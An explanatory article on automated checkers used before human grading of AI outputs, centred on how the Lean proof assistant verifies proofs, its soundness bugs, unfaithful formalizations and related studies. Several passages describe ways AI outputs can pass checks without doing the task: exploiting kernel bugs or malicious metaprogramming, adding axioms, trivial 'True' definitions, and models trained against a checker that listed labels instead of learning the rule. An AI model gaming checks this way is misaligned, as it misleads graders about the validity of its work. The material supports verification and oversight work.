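# Automated checkers as a first filter before people grade AI outputs

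## What a first-pass checker can and cannot decide

A first-pass checker is a program that tests an output against a fixed rule before any person grades it. Four kinds matter most for AI outputs. A proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A unit checker tracks units such as metres, seconds and kilograms through a calculation. A citation lookup searches bibliographic databases for the works a text cites. Most of these tools are older than today's AI systems and began as checks on human work. They matter more now because AI systems write faster than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that only about 42%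 of the main results came with a version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

Suppose someone asks an AI system how long a water tank takes to drain through a hole in its base, and gets a two-page report. The report derives the formula T = (A/a) × √(2h/g), where A is the cross-sectional area of the tank, a is the area of the hole, h is the depth of the water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It includes a short script that computes T and prints 1,010 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for a tank of 2 square metres, a hole of 10 square centimetres and water 1.25 metres deep. The report ends with six references.

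Once someone has translated the derivation into formal language, a proof assistant can confirm that the formula follows from the starting equation, in which water leaves the hole at a speed of √(2gh). A test suite can run the script on cases with known answers: an empty tank should take no time to drain, and a tank four times as deep should take twice as long. A unit checker can confirm that √(2h/g) is in seconds. The check would fail if the AI system had left out the root, because 2h/g is in square seconds. The citation lookup can search for each title, author and identifier, and flag any reference without a match.

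An answer can pass all four checks and still be badly wrong. A jet of water narrows as it leaves a sharp-edged hole, so the real flow is only about 0.6 times what the formula assumes, and the tank takes closer to 28 minutes to drain. Hydraulic engineers correct for this with a factor called the discharge coefficient. None of the checks detects that it is missing. The coefficient is a pure number, so leaving it out doesn't change the units. The formula still follows from the starting equation, the script still computes the formula, and the two tests give the same results with or without the coefficient. The checks also don't test whether the six cited works support the text.

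The precise statement of what a checker tests for is its specification: a formal theorem, a test suite, a set of dimensions, a bibliographic record. A false accept is an output that the checker passes although it has a fault that matters to the grader. A false reject is an acceptable output that the checker flags or fails, as when a lookup finds no match for a genuine engineering memorandum that no database lists. A fault still present in an output that has passed is a residual error, and the missing coefficient is one. (The more familiar phrase "false positive" is treacherous here, since some authors use it for a bad output accepted and others for a good output flagged.)

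### A pass means only that the output meets the specification

The four tools differ but share a structure. A person or program extracts the part of the output to be tested and converts it into a form the checker accepts. The checker then applies its rule and returns a pass, a fail or a flag for human review. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what the tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A well-validated tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but nothing in the tool ensures that the artefact correctly represents the claim.

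Suppose someone claims that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places. Lean can prove the claim false if "0.37" means exactly 37/100, and true if it means a value rounded to two decimal places. Both verdicts are correct, and only the person who made the claim can say which meaning they intended.

Whether an output passes a checker depends on which defects the checker's rules cover. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that manage computer networks, describes a test of two checkers on the same files. The experimenters took six sound files of evidence and made 24 altered copies, each with one of four kinds of defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. All 24 passed the system's existing automatic gate, whose rules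 did not cover those defects. A second checker, with rules for exactly these four kinds, rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound files. Its perfect score is unsurprising because its makers knew which defects to look for, and it would presumably have missed a fifth kind.

A specification can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train AI models. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of common programs for marking mathematical answers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer but written differently, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Such programs seldom accept wrong answers and usually err by rejecting correct ones, while test suites tend to err the other way. But Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of error depends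 more on what a checker tests and who built it than on the type of tool it is.

### Rejecting, flagging and annotating

What these mistakes cost depends on what people do with the verdict.

When a checker rejects an output outright, no person reads it, so false rejections go unnoticed. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system for research whose stages end in short checking programs. Each program either accepts the work or gives a reason for refusing it, and after a refusal the AI agent must keep working until the program accepts or the agent runs out of steps. One rule refuses any draft research idea that claims to be "first" or to have "no prior work", because a limited literature search cannot support such a claim. The rule is sensible, but an idea that really was the first of its kind would also lose the claim, and nobody would know.

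When a checker only flags outputs, a person makes the final decision. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its tool flagged references it could not find online, and a person then confirmed those it had marked as AI fakes, according to The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026). Checking a wrongly flagged reference takes a person a few minutes, which is tolerable until the volume grows. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a screening of more than 125 million references in biomedical papers, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the project's greatest technical difficulty. At that scale, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave people to review about 125,000 sound references.

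Annotation marks part of an output as checked so that the reader can skip it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends this for mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, while the theorem takes one line. If both are written in Lean, the reader can leave the proof to the software and check only that the formal statement expresses the theorem. A false accept is the more harmful mistake here, because the annotation steers the reader away from the fault. Miranda himself considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

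Eigner and colleagues propose that a person review the claims on which tools disagree or whose wording is ambiguous, and spend less time on claims that several different tools have proved. They do not guarantee that this sorting works, because a claim will appear to have no problems if every tool was given the same misreading of it. How much grading time this saves depends on how much the checker removes and how much work it takes to correct its mistakes.

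### How a fixed rule differs from an AI judge

Many developers now use a language model to grade another model's output before any person reads it, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The verdict depends on how the judge model interprets its prompt, and it can change even when the prompt and the output stay the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13.3% of repeated trials at temperature 1, a setting that lets the model vary its wording. At temperature 0, which removes most of that variation, the figure fell to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Both are small models from an earlier generation, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges. A compiler or a unit checker, by contrast, returns the same verdict every time if the input and the software version are the same.

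Repeatability is only part of the difference between fixed rules and AI judges, and perhaps the less important part. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI judges that scored school essays and found that most were highly consistent from one run to the next, but consistently wrong, each in its own direction. The best judge's error was smaller than the gap between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets. A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong, but people can read it, find the mistake and correct it.

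A rule-based checker is not always more accurate than an AI judge. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested one of each on the same AI-written statements about molecular formulas. The checker caught 92% of the errors, but only about half of the statements it flagged were actually wrong. The judge caught 71% of the errors, and 86% of its flags were correct. A grader who wants to miss few errors would choose the checker, but one who has no time for false alarms might reasonably prefer the judge.

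Eloquent wording does not affect a fixed check, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends using fixed checks wherever they exist. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite work in which AI judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. But an AI model can pass a fixed check without doing the task. In another study they cite, models had to infer a general rule from examples, and the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

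A fixed check also has to be possible, and somebody has to write it for each task. Language models' answers about whether a criterion can be checked mechanically are unreliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that every model it tested tended to overestimate what mechanical checks can do. The evidence comes from 73 criteria in one company's credit software, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size. The paper's remedy is to write the check and run it.

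In practice, checkers can combine the two kinds of tool. A language model may pull the references out of a manuscript or translate a theorem into Lean, and a fixed rule then checks the result. Topaz's screening system included a language model at an early stage, followed by human reviewers, and GPTZero's citation tool is itself an AI agent. In a mixed tool, only the part that follows the fixed rule is strictly repeatable. If the model makes an extraction error, the rule is applied to that error as if it were part of the original output.

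### Errors of effort and errors of knowledge

Residual errors can be effort-limited or knowledge-limited. A moderately qualified reader, with a sound scientific education but no special knowledge of the subject, would find an effort-limited error given enough time and care, but would miss a knowledge-limited error however long they looked, because seeing it takes specialist knowledge. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow made a similar distinction in psychology in 1975, arguing that added effort improves performance on most tasks up to a point, after which it achieves nothing because the limit lies in the data (recounted in Smith, *Course Handout*, 2003).

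Catching invented references takes effort rather than expertise. At least three reviewers assess each NeurIPS submission, yet GPTZero found at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 accepted papers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that one paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". A reviewer doesn't need to understand machine learning to be suspicious of those names, or to type a title into a search engine.

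The missing discharge coefficient is knowledge-limited. A careful reader who didn't know there was something to look up could rework every line of the drainage report and find nothing wrong. The boundary is not sharp, because anyone who thought to look up flow through a hole would find the coefficient within minutes. Experts who assessed AI answers about scholarly papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) encountered similar faults. Some found that the model had conflated distinct technical concepts, and five worried about plausible but incorrect statements that would mislead non-experts.

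The errors that mechanical checks remove should be mostly effort-limited. Somebody has to write the specification before the output arrives, so a check covers faults that people can describe in advance, and a patient reader could usually find those too. But a tired reader skims, while the program applies the same rule to the fortieth reference as to the first. This is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong in either direction.

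The checks may leave many effort-limited errors behind. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system of the same name that wrote 166 papers. Its writing stage checked citations and compared the reported numbers with the source files. Human reviewers with access to the code and logs then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. Sixteen reviews still mentioned invented citations, and 37 mentioned internal inconsistencies such as contradictory numbers. Flawed experimental design was the most common complaint, with 64 reviews, which is roughly what the hypothesis would predict. But Tang and colleagues do not report how many errors of each kind the checks had already removed, and without that count the pattern is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

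A rule can also carry its author's expertise. Two thirds of the refusals in *OmniScientist* concerned the choice of results rather than arithmetic. The AI agent had run many analyses, and the draft presented a statistically non-significant result as a finding. Recognising that fault takes some statistical training, and the program caught it because someone with that training had written the rule. Proof assistants are the hardest case for the hypothesis. A false step deep in a research proof can escape every reader outside the specialism, however patient, but a proof assistant will reject it.

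## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Programming languages have long used types to catch mistakes. A type is a kind of value, such as a natural number (5) or a piece of text ("tank"). A program that takes the square root of "tank" fails the type check. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value, or term, of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

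Suppose an AI system has to prove that n² is even whenever 4 divides n. It may use two facts: a number divisible by 4 is even, and an even number has an even square. Its submission could look like this, where the sign ∣ means "divides":

```
theorem square_even (n : Nat) (h1 : 4 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n)
    (h2 : 2 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * n) : 4 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * n := by
  intro p
  exact h2 (h1 p)
```

The first two lines give the statement, with the two facts named h1 and h2. The last two lines are tactics, commands that build the proof term. `intro p` assumes there is a proof, p, that 4 divides n. The next line applies h1 to p, which gives a proof that n is even, and then applies h2 to the result. The finished term is `fun p => h2 (h1 p)`, a function that takes p and returns a proof that n² is even.

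Lean passes this term to its kernel, a small program that works out the term's type from the inside out. The innermost part, p, has type 4 ∣ n, which h1 accepts, so h1 p has type 2 ∣ n. Since h2 accepts that type, h2 (h1 p) has type 2 ∣ n * n. The whole function therefore has type 4 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * n, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Suppose the AI system skips a step and writes `exact h2 p`. The function h2 needs a proof that 2 divides n, but p is a proof that 4 divides n. Lean rejects the submission and reports the mismatch, although the theorem is true and most human readers would fill in the missing step without noticing. Lean's front end normally catches such an error before the term reaches the kernel. If the faulty term reached the kernel by another route, the kernel would make the same comparison and reject it.

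The tactics can be badly written or come from an unreliable language model, because the kernel rechecks whatever term they produce. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the kernel's size as a couple of thousand lines of code. Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, has more than two million lines.

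A proof that passes the checker is free of several faults that a human referee might miss. A gap in the argument produces a mismatch like the one above. A proof by induction needs one term for zero and another for the step from n to n + 1, so a missing case leaves the term incomplete. If a proof cites an invented lemma, Lean reports an unknown name because the library has no such entry. A proof with an algebra mistake also fails, because no term has a false equation as its type. The kernel can detect all of these faults without any information about the subject.

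A failed check shows only that this term does not prove this statement. The statement may still be true, and the idea behind the proof may be sound.

### What a pass depends on

The kernel must be correct, and so must the axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians group related objects and treat them as equal. The third picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty.

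A pass also depends on the library's definitions, which can differ from common usage: Mathlib defines x/0 as 0, for instance. Finally, the computer that builds the proof must be secure. Tactics are programs and can do anything a program can do. A malicious library can take over the machine that builds it, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that no later check on that machine means anything. (Whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim is a separate question.)

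In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao expected a wave of claimed solutions to ten challenge problems and listed the main weaknesses of AI-generated Lean proofs. He considers a correctly used formalization extremely strong evidence, but he warned that one can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if no Lean expert has supervised the AI system. The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It may also rely on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that interferes with how Lean processes the proof. The formal statement may contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, which is a particular risk when AI also wrote the statement.

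Adding an axiom is the simplest of these, since anyone can declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The placeholder `sorry`, which people write where they intend to fill in a step later, has a similar effect because Lean treats it as an axiom that can prove anything. Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a finished proof, but the mark also appears when the proof uses a lemma whose own proof is only `sorry`.

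The Lean manual describes a series of checks for such problems. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. This reveals placeholders, added axioms and any calculation that Lean's compiler performed without the kernel rechecking it.

A metaprogram can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel, so a clean list of axioms does not guarantee that the proof is valid. The tool lean4checker catches theorems added this way by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel. Its results are reliable only if the stored files are well formed and nobody has changed the meaning of the notation in the theorem.

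The strongest audit uses a program called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof and checks that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, a copy of the tool's documentation, warns that no one had yet independently tested the tool's resistance to malicious input.

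The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards. But it also places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to deceive. Comparator seems a sensible default for grading many AI proofs of one theorem, because the same trusted file works for every submission.

### Bugs in Lean itself

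Some faults lie outside the kernel and affect only what the user sees. In May 2025, Lean users discussed an older version that had dropped an error message, so a proof of a contradiction seemed to pass. Morrison (2025) classified this as an interface bug, because Lean had never stored the false theorem and no other proof could use it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a fault in a text-slicing function let a nonsensical proof of the theorem get Lean's check marks, although the kernel's logic was sound.

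A soundness bug, by contrast, lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. One such bug can be enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Several were discovered in 2026, some through AI systems. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was unaffected.

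Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeated arithmetic. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it because the code for one kind of definition lacked a check. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to the post-mortem that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator offered no protection by itself this time.

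Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz case only partly supports this. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, but only because that version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had adapted that part of the official code. The Lean Language Reference records another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. A second kernel therefore adds protection, but less than it would if the kernels' bugs were fully independent.

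These bugs matter more for deliberate tricks than for honest mistakes. The Collatz bug could be reached only through metaprogramming, which an ordinary faulty proof would not contain. But some developers train AI models by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, which would also reward exploits. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post, records a wager on whether an incorrect AI-generated proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. The Collatz file did not survive such scrutiny, because anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheating.

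The developers have responded by testing the checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes fixes for three soundness issues that AI-driven testing found. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site run by Lean, tests the available kernels on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject.

### A proof too long to read

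In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, so the checkers had to do nearly all the refereeing.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had proposed four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* applies these questions to Alpöge's proof.

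The statement was already in Mathlib, and Alpöge had not written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Dozens of people compiled the proof, and comparator confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files, replayed them through the official kernel and found only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

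The fourth question is the hardest to settle because nobody can rule out an undiscovered bug. But several kernels accepted the proof, and two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result a day after its release.

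These checks took little computer time. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Lean4lean at first didn't finish five files because they hit its limit on computation steps, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Without that second run, a grader might have counted five sound files as failures.

Mathematicians take longer to accept a proof. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require that a proof be published, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

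### How many AI proofs the check rejects

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems produce proofs that Lean accepts. It tested 13 models on 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, in fields such as analysis, probability and number theory. Each problem was stated in both ordinary language and Lean. The models could search Mathlib and run Lean code for up to 40 turns before submitting a proof. The researchers used the same versions of Lean and Mathlib throughout and rejected any proof that declared its own axioms.

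The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the problems. The runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 18.5%, and the weakest model solved 3%. Averaged over all 13 models, about 87% of attempts failed. These failures include attempts in which the model never submitted a proof, but not the drafts that models abandoned along the way. Some models kept searching the library for lemmas that did not exist.

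Lean rejected the failed attempts without anyone having to read them, which avoids a lot of work if the goal is a valid Lean proof. If the goal is to grade mathematical reasoning, some of those rejections may be wrong, because a model can understand an argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. Ravi and colleagues leave open how much of the difficulty comes from translating arguments into Lean.

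The failure rate also goes out of date quickly. The test used models from 2025. By January 2026, a specialised system had solved 668 of 672 formal problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, according to the lecture notes on *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

### What it costs to put a proof into Lean

Checking a formal proof takes little effort, but writing one has usually been slow. The de Bruijn factor measures how much longer a formal proof is, as the ratio of its length to that of the human proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of that field's theorems are in Lean. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when every concept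 it needs is already in the library.

Formalizing a research proof can take years. Thomas Hales announced a project in January 2003 to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and completed it in August 2014. In 2023, Tao and his collaborators took only about three weeks to formalize a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sums of sets. But they had a team of volunteers, and Computational Complexity says Tao's fame helped attract them. An ordinary paper is unlikely to attract the same help. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that volunteers, including software engineers who gave a few hours at weekends, also helped formalize the prime number theorem.

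AI tools have made people more accurate at formalizing proofs, but the evidence that they save time is weaker. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) asked seven people to each formalize six problems and their proofs, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the probability of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). They had no significant effect on time, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a saving or a loss of more than 40 minutes per problem. The study took place before coding agents, which can write and test code on their own, became widespread.

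More recent projects use machines for much of the work. One, described in the lecture notes, formalized a whole research paper. An AI prover completed 84 of the paper's 88 pieces, while a person set the scope and made the final decisions. Computing costs can be modest for textbook problems. In the tests by Ravi and colleagues, each attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 took about 67 minutes and cost $1.34, or about $4 per accepted proof.

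That price excludes the human work that comes first. Someone must add the necessary definitions to the library before anyone can state a theorem, and Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that could already be stated in Mathlib. Six experienced Lean users wrote the 200 formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each one for mistranslations.

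## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

People have to look for mistranslations because the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, not against what its author meant. A formal statement that compiles but differs in meaning from the original is an unfaithful formalization. Lean can accept a correct proof of such a statement even though it doesn't prove the intended theorem.

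Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and resisted proof for centuries, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This short Lean file appears to settle it (∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and"):

```
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h1 : n > 2) (h2 : 2 ∣ n) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, Nat.Prime p ∧ n = p + q := by
  exact ⟨2, n - 2, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The proof takes p = 2 and q = n − 2, so for n = 10 it gives 2 + 8. It contains no `sorry` and adds no axiom, and Lean accepts it. Lean does not check the name `goldbach` against the statement. The error is in the second line, which requires p to be prime but not q. With `Nat.Prime q` added, the statement would be the real conjecture and this proof would fail.

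Other mistakes make the statement false, so Lean would accept a "disproof" of Goldbach. Omitting the hypothesis n > 2 makes 2 a counterexample. Swapping the quantifiers requires a single pair of primes to sum to every even n, but no pair sums to both 4 and 6.

A bad definition is harder to spot than an error in the theorem statement itself because it may be hundreds of lines away. Suppose a file states Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines a "prime" as a number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so n = 1 + (n − 1) proves the formal statement but not the conjecture.

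Lean's conventions can also spoil a translation that looks exact. Mathlib's rule that x/0 = 0 lets one prove that some real number has a reciprocal of zero. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 2 = 0. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) met the second problem in *LEAN-GAP* while translating exercises from Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra*. One exercise takes an odd prime p and a positive integer n, and asks the reader to prove that (1 + p)^(p^(n−2)) does not leave remainder 1 on division by p^n. For n = 1 the exponent is 1/p, which makes no sense here, so a human reader silently assumes n ≥ 2. In Lean, n − 2 becomes 0 and the exponent becomes 1. The formal statement is then false for p = 3, because 4 does leave remainder 1 on division by 3.

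Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found this counterexample, and the mathematicians added the condition n ≥ 2. The translation had followed the exercise closely, but the textbook had left the condition out.

### How often a statement that compiles is unfaithful

Published rates of formal statements that miss the intended meaning are high, though none is exact. Lee and colleagues report that 60.7% of the syntactically valid statements written for FormalMATH, a 2025 collection of formal problems, failed a check of their meaning. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, and the models that wrote the statements are no longer current.

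Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison on all 1,966 exercises in the textbook. GPT-5, given one attempt at each, produced at least one compiling statement for 44.1% of them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the same model but could read the compiler's error messages and try again, which raised the figure to 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared every file with its exercise, whether or not the file compiled. It judged 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's faithful to the exercise, a much smaller gain than the one in compiling.

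Opus judged another 38.4% of all the Codex files partly faithful, typically because a condition was missing, and the last 10% or so unfaithful or vacuous. Too few exercises failed to compile to explain the gap. The judge is a bigger weakness, because Lee and colleagues did not calibrate its scores against expert review, and they treat the results as a comparison between models. "About half" is therefore a rough guide to how often a compiled translation of graduate algebra is fully faithful.

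Some of the failures are crude enough for a text search to catch. Lee and colleagues list eleven suspicious patterns, such as a theorem whose conclusion is simply `True`, or a condition replaced by `True`. GPT-5's output included 14 definitions that set a mathematical concept equal to `True`, so any theorem claiming the concept holds is trivial. Lean accepts these statements because they are trivially true.

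Exercises that require an answer need another safeguard. In one, the solver must give the order of each element in the group of integers modulo 12, meaning the fewest copies of the element that add up to 0. A solver could define the answer for each element as "the order of that element", and Lean would accept the proof because both sides of the equation would be identical. Lee and colleagues wrote a separate script to check that submitted answers meet each problem's requirements.

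### What automatic critics catch

Several groups have built AI critics that compare a formal statement with its original. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CriticLean*, tested such critics on 500 pairs of statements, half of them with correct formalizations. Of the 250 incorrect formalizations, 200 compiled but had the wrong meaning, and 50 did not compile.

The most accurate critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 95.6% of the correct pairs and caught 82.8% of the incorrect ones. The second figure slightly overstates its ability to judge meaning, because 50 of the incorrect pairs failed to compile and came with the compiler's error message. If it caught all 50, it caught 157 (78.5%) of the 200 that compiled but had the wrong meaning. A smaller model that Peng and colleagues trained for the task caught more of the incorrect pairs (85.6%) but passed fewer of the correct ones (88.4%). Older general-purpose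 models accepted far too many incorrect pairs. GPT-4o, for example, caught only 40% of them.

Suppose a grader has 1,000 compiled statements, half of them unfaithful, and a critic as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the whole test. The critic would pass 478 of the faithful statements and 86 of the unfaithful ones, so about 15% of the statements it passes would be unfaithful. That error rate may be tolerable for training data, but the critic's approval is a poor basis for telling a reader that a theorem needs no further attention.

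Explaining the fault is harder than noticing it. In the FormalRx challenge, held at a 2026 workshop on AI for mathematics, systems had to decide whether a formalization matched its original, correct it, locate the error and assign it to one of 28 categories. Vu, Nguyen and Luong (2026), in *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1*, report that their system's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.73, where F1 combines how many errors a system finds with how many of its alarms are right, and 1 is perfect. Its corrections were 77% accurate, but its overall score was only 0.34, which suggests that locating and classifying the errors lowered the overall score. These are one team's results and may not be the best in the challenge.

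A prover can also help by trying to refute the statement. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove or refute each formal statement. If it finds a counterexample, it marks the statement as incorrect and sends it for review against the textbook. A second review uses a growing catalogue of known loopholes. Refutation would catch the version of Goldbach without n > 2, as it caught the exercise with the missing n ≥ 2. It would not catch the version in the Lean file above, because that version is true, and the only warning sign there is that the proof was too easy.

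### Checking statements took the most work

Once Lee and colleagues had their software in place, extracting the exercises from the book and translating them took little human effort. Comparing the formal statements with the originals was the most time-consuming and technical step. At least two readers, drawn from mathematicians with doctorates and advanced graduate students, checked each exercise. The first rewrote it as a self-contained claim, stating any assumptions inherited from the chapter, and prepared the Lean version. The second compared the claim with the Lean version. By the time of the paper, they had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises.

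These statements are hard to check partly because they come without proofs, and a failed proof often exposes a bad statement. Mathlib also lacked some of the objects the statements refer to. One exercise involves identifying a group as the Frobenius group of order 20, which the team had to define by two generators and three relations. Lean can confirm that the definition is well formed, but the reader has to know that those relations produce the Frobenius group.

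Mathematicians make such mistakes too. In another exercise, the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order, but the version a team member wrote by hand kept the original order. The order makes no difference for ordinary numbers, so a reader who tried a few numerical examples would not have noticed the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 found it, and Lee and colleagues recommend using AI models as second readers, with people making the final decision.

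### What an expert objected to after the proof was complete

Someone who wants to build on a formal proof has to read more than the main theorem. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) followed a proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry, through two rounds of expert review. They wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the AI agent could not make the theorem trivial by inventing its own definitions. They also gave the agent, Claude Code, a textbook proof to follow. It produced a complete version of about 5,000 lines in nine active days.

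One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reading it. The overall argument was sound and followed the textbook. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent had written 62 of its own, and the expert considered only one of them well made. One definition just renamed an inequality. Another duplicated an existing library construction under a long name that referred to three concepts unrelated to it. Many intermediate results were too narrow to reuse. For example, instead of proving a general lemma that x equals y, the agent sometimes proved only that y is zero if x is, because that was all the next step needed.

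AI agents spent two weeks revising the code. They carried out the specific requests, such as renaming files and generalizing particular theorems, but the definitions did not noticeably improve. When the expert asked for a usable set of basic facts about cohomology, the agent wrote nearly 800 lines, most of them tailored to whichever proof it was working on.

These objections concern whether other people can use the code, not whether the theorem is true, and they come from a single project whose reviewer was also an author. But Ilin and Nugent could ignore the 62 definitions when judging whether the theorem was true only because the main statement did not use them. When a theorem's statement uses definitions that an AI system wrote, someone has to read them before relying on the result.

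### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a public database of them. They make a good test because each is short, but the wording does not always specify exactly what Erdős wanted.

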